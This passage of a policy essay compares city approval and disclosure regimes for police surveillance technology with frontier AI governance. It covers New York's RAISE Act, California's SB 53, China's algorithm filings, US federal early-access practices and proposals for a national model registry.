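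Neither law gives an official the power to refuse a release. New York came closer with the bill its legislature passed in 2025, which would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text replaced the whole article and has no such rule. An early draft would also have required outside auditors, but legislators later dropped that duty, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

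Under these laws, a developer sets its own rules and can face a penalty for breaking them. This is a stronger check than New York City's POST Act, under which police who broke their published drone policy only had to rewrite it. But a developer can also rewrite its framework to weaken a commitment it expects to break, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Having to explain the change publicly may be a fairly strong deterrent for a company that cares about its reputation.

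### Filing in China and early access in the United States

Since August 2023, China's interim rules on generative AI have required a company to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes most public chatbots. The filing works like a licence because a company can't open the service to the public until the regulator has accepted it. The regulator reported that 302 generative AI services had completed the process by the end of 2024.

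Companies therefore have a very strong incentive to file. China's system resembles San Francisco's block on buying new technology without a policy in this way, and it supports the idea that organisations file when they need something in return. But the public list gives little more than each service's name, company, location and filing date. The assessments focus heavily on political content, and residents have no hearing at which to object. A government can use its power to refuse filings to serve its own priorities without being answerable to anyone. The rules also exclude services not offered to the public, so a company need not file a model it uses only internally.

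The United States federal government now has something like a power to refuse releases of AI models, though no law clearly grants it. A June 2026 executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement but called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request.

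These interventions affected deployment far more directly than any published filing has. But The Information reported in November 2026, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration would not disclose details of the framework, so outsiders can't judge whether the government stopped a dangerous model, made a mistake, or wanted something else from the company. City approval laws combine a power to refuse with a public file, so residents can judge the council as well as the police. For frontier models, California and New York have provided the public file and the federal government has used the power to refuse, but no American law yet combines the two.

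### Proposals for a national model registry

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, proposed a different arrangement. They argued that governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose, and that companies could only guess what their competitors had. Their registry would work as follows:

1. The government sets a threshold based on a model's size and capabilities, near or slightly above those of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.
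2. Developers of models above the threshold confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. They do not hand over the model or the data.
3. It becomes illegal to deploy an unregistered model or to use its services, so customers have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

The third step matters most because it gives the developer something to lose and every business customer a reason to check that a model is registered. It also creates a way to stop a model. Hadfield and colleagues suggest removing developers from the registry for inadequate or deceptive disclosures, which would amount to a ban because using an unregistered model would be illegal. They do not propose that officials refuse a model for being dangerous, but they call registration a foundation for licensing where society later wants it.

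*AI Model Registries* (2024), a report by McKernon, Glasser, Hadfield and colleagues, later set out a fuller version of the proposal. Developers would report commercial and safety information about each qualifying model before its public release.

Frontier developers already spend enormous sums on training and have most of the information they would need to register, so cost, the most obvious objection, is probably not the best one. Hadfield and colleagues kept their proposal light partly to limit the cost. The burden would be heavier for smaller companies and for people who share models freely online, if the threshold covered them. A ban on using unregistered models would also be very hard to enforce against someone who runs a downloaded foreign model on their own computer.

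Secrecy is a more serious problem. Hadfield and colleagues want the registry to be confidential to protect trade secrets, with some other information made public. A confidential registry can help officials who have the power and expertise to act, but it doesn't show journalists or voters whether those officials are acting. It would also attract hackers. Confidential filings are still better than none, but someone outside the agency, such as an auditor who reports to a legislature, would have to check that officials read them.

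Over time, thresholds based on computing power can also come to include models that no longer matter and miss some that do. Suppose, with invented rates, that leading developers use four times as much computing power each year, while better methods halve the amount needed for a given ability. After three years, a threshold originally set at the frontier would be 64 times below it (4 × 4 × 4) and would cover many ordinary models. A model as capable as the one the threshold was designed for would need only an eighth as much computing power, so it would not have to be registered.

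The proposal partly addresses this by including capabilities in the threshold. But capabilities are harder to measure than computing power, and a developer may not know whether its model qualifies until it has trained and tested it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. A developer's size is easier to establish than a model's abilities, and rules for the whole company can cover models it has not released. However, a small company with an unusually powerful model may face lighter rules, as it would in New York if its revenue were under $500 million.

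### City findings that carry over

The problem of deciding what counts as new seems likely to recur with frontier developers. New York's police decided that new robots fell under an old camera policy. A frontier developer likewise decides when a model has been "substantially modified" and needs a new transparency report. The RAISE Act only requires it to explain in its framework how it decides. Developers update their models often, and a series of small changes could add up to a very different model without ever requiring a report. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring new reports on a fixed schedule, such as every six months.

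Developers are also likely to submit vague filings, as New York's police did. A developer could write that it "assesses risks before deployment and applies appropriate safeguards". The RAISE Act calls for detail, but its legislative findings state that some developers' voluntary disclosures have not been consistent or sufficient, so there is reason to expect the same problems in some required disclosures. The Act lets the office write more precise rules, which would help. An auditor can check a framework that names a test, a score and what the developer will do if the model exceeds that score.

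Even a precise document doesn't show what happens in practice. New York City's inspector general found the edited photographs and fake social media accounts by interviewing officers. The RAISE Act lets the state's new office collect reports and ask for more information, but it doesn't expressly authorize the office to inspect a developer or interview its staff. The attorney general can punish a false statement only if someone discovers that it is false. Whistleblowers may therefore matter as much here as leaks have in the cities, and SB 53 protects some employees who report serious safety risks.

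Specific public facts about misuse also seem important, since they helped end San Diego's use of plate readers. An anonymised annual total of AI safety incidents would be much less likely to have such an effect, because readers couldn't tell which developer or model was involved. Some details are worth keeping secret, since describing a security failure can help someone repeat it. But it will often be safe to name the developer once it has fixed the problem.

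### City findings that do not carry over

A registry of frontier models should be much easier to keep complete than San Francisco's, at least for released models. San Francisco has dozens of departments and thousands of possible purchases, and an outsider may never learn that a detective borrowed a device. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and they advertise their releases, so a missing report would be obvious within days.

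This advantage disappears for models that a developer uses only internally. Under the RAISE Act, "deploying" a model means making it available to someone else, so internal use does not require a transparency report. A developer might use its most capable model for months to write software or do research before the public hears of it. New York's confidential summaries partly fill this gap, although developers can ask for a different schedule. A public registry of releases would omit these models, much as the cities' lists omit tools that officers use informally.

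Outsiders can also check filings about released models more easily than filings about police technology. Researchers can often test a public AI model and compare their results with the developer's, whereas residents can't borrow a city's licence plate reader to see how often it misreads a plate. This could make false or empty reports riskier for developers than they were for the police. Customers can also switch to another model, so disclosure may change their behaviour as restaurant grades did. But disclosure offers less protection against the harms these laws mainly address, because most victims of a cyberattack or biological weapon would not be the developer's customers.

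The largest difference is that frontier models have no equivalent of a city council, which controls the police department's budget and can end its programmes. A frontier developer is a private company with customers in many countries, and no local body has authority over all of them. A national legislature could create an approval process, but it could hardly vote on each model. San Diego's first approval took eight months, and by then a developer may well have released a better model. An expert agency with short deadlines would be more practical. A council vote is valuable partly because it is public, so the agency would need to publish its reasons.

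Delay would also be more dangerous when a company publishes a model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies. A city that regrets buying cameras can switch them off, as San Diego did within a day, and a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers almost as quickly. For downloadable models, a filing on the day of release, which the RAISE Act allows, comes too late to prevent anything.
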